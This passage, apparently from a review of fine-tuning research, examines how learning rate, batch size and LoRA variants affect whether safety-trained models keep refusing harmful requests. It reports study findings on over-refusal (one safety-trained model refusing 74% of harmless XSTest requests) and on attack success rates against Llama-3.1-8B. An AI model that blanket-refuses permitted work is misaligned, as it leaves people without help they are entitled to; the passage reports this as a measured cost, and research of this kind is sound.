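| No fine-tuning | | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA | Highest accuracy | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA | Fewest harmful answers | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA | Highest accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A result from one dataset may not hold on another. The safest SafeLoRA model had learned little mathematics, but the most accurate one kept nearly all of the improvement and gave less than half as many harmful answers as ordinary LoRA. On the science problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

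The proposal only works for tasks whose answers a program can check, which excludes general instruction data such as Alpaca. It also doesn't guarantee that the methods' best checkpoints will be equally accurate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues themselves kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so their study provides little evidence about its effect. They also reduced the batch size from 16 to 8 or 4 when memory ran short, which may explain some of the differences between models or datasets.

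### How an untuned batch size can mislead

Research on LoRA has already produced contradictory results for this reason. PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants that differ from ordinary LoRA in their starting values. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix and MiLoRA from weak ones, yet each variant's developers reported better results than ordinary LoRA on what seem to be the same tests.

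Lee and Lee traced the contradiction to batch size. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and MiLoRA's developers had used smaller batches than PiSSA's. When each method used its best batch size, ordinary LoRA beat both on mathematics. Lee and Lee tuned the learning rate separately for every batch size, so a poor learning rate does not explain the reversal.

*Learning Rate Matters* puts more weight on the learning rate. Of the 64 LoRA papers it reviewed, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Its own results for ordinary LoRA on mathematics, with a Gemma model of one billion weights, show how a fixed rate can mislead:

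| Batch size | Accuracy at a learning rate of 0.00002 | Best accuracy | Learning rate for the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.2% | 20.0% | 0.0002 |
| 64 | 9.1% | 20.5% | 0.00063 |
| 128 | 7.0% | 20.3% | 0.0011 |

Large batches seem harmful when the learning rate is fixed, but the difference disappears when the rate is tuned. Lee and Lee object that *Learning Rate Matters* tried too few batch sizes, and that tuning the learning rate cannot always make up for a bad batch size. The two papers partly agree, because *Learning Rate Matters* also found that the best achievable accuracy starts to fall when batches become too large.

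Neither study measured refusal, but the same bias could easily affect safety results, because a model that has learned less of the new task may also have kept more of its refusals.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a safety-trained model on 12,800 harmless mathematics examples. All the numbers here are invented. After one epoch, the attack success rate (ASR) is 21% with a batch size of 16 and 9% with a batch size of 128, which suggests that large batches protect refusal. But the first run took 800 steps and the second only 100. The researcher then trains two more models, with the learning-rate schedule fitted to the new number of steps:

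| Batch size | Steps | Epochs | ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 800 | 1 | 21% | 62% |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 9% | 48% |
| 16 | 100 | 0.125 | 9% | 47% |
| 128 | 800 | 8 | 21% | 63% |

At equal steps, batch size makes no difference to safety. The larger batch had seemed safer because the model took fewer steps, which is also why it learned less mathematics. If the last run had reached 63% accuracy with an attack success rate of only 12%, the larger batch would have had a real advantage, though the researcher would still have needed to rule out an effect of repeating the data eight times.

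### What would a fair comparison need?

| Control | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Equal steps or equal training loss | Crediting the batch size for an effect of fewer updates |
| Equal performance on the new task | Calling a setting safe when the model has learned less |
| A learning rate tuned for each rank and batch size | Comparing one setting at its best with another at its worst |
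| Several seeds per setting | Mistaking luck for an effect |
| Separate tests for new requests, prefilling and persistence | Treating one kind of robustness as proof of the others |
| Checks for coherence and over-refusal | Counting nonsense as harm, or blanket refusal as good judgment |
| The same prompts, chat format and temperature, with two judges | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model |

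Safety fine-tuning has no separate new task, so researchers could instead match runs on how often the models refuse familiar harmful requests, then compare how they handle unfamiliar requests, harmful openings and later fine-tuning. Testing only familiar requests is not enough to compare the models, since the four in *LoX* looked almost equally safe until later fine-tuning.

Safety training can reduce unsafe answers while sharply increasing over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to refuse manipulative political requests. Unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

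Details of the test can matter as much as the training settings. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat format, token filter and numerical precision. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, but only 47% of the time without a system message.

Researchers can't hold everything else fixed when they compare batch sizes. If two runs take the same number of steps, the one with the larger batch trains on more data. Tuning the learning rate for each batch size shows which batch size works best in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the learning rate may also change. Researchers may need to compare batch sizes with both tuned and fixed learning rates. They should tune the learning rate on the task or on separate validation data, since tuning it on the final safety test would favor whichever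 setting got the most attempts.

Five seeds per setting would be enough to detect large effects. If the standard deviation between seeds is four points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a margin of error of about six points. With a standard deviation of two points, the margin is about three.

Running the full set of controls takes a lot of compute. Each of Lee and Lee's curves of accuracy against batch size required 135 training runs (nine batch sizes, about five learning rates and three seeds) and about 1,058 GPU hours, without any safety tests. They found that the best batch size hardly depended on rank or model size but did depend on the amount of data, so a search could save compute by using a small model and a low rank with the full dataset. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also works for refusal.

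### Which models does the evidence cover?

Most of the evidence comes from open models with up to about 14 billion weights. One exception is the Qwen model with 32 billion weights in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

Commercial fine-tuning services are hard to study because the company controls part of the process. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before, whereas the open models complied with more. OpenAI's training log showed a check against its usage policies before the new model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also adds safeguards during or after training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the training itself affected refusal.

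The public evidence on learning rate, batch size and rank comes mainly from academic groups working with models much smaller than those of leading laboratories. These laboratories may have run similar sweeps on their own models without publishing them. The study by Kim and colleagues is probably the closest example of a sweep from a large company. Microsoft Research lists it among its publications, but its first author did the work during an internship at Oxford, and the models had only one to seven billion weights.
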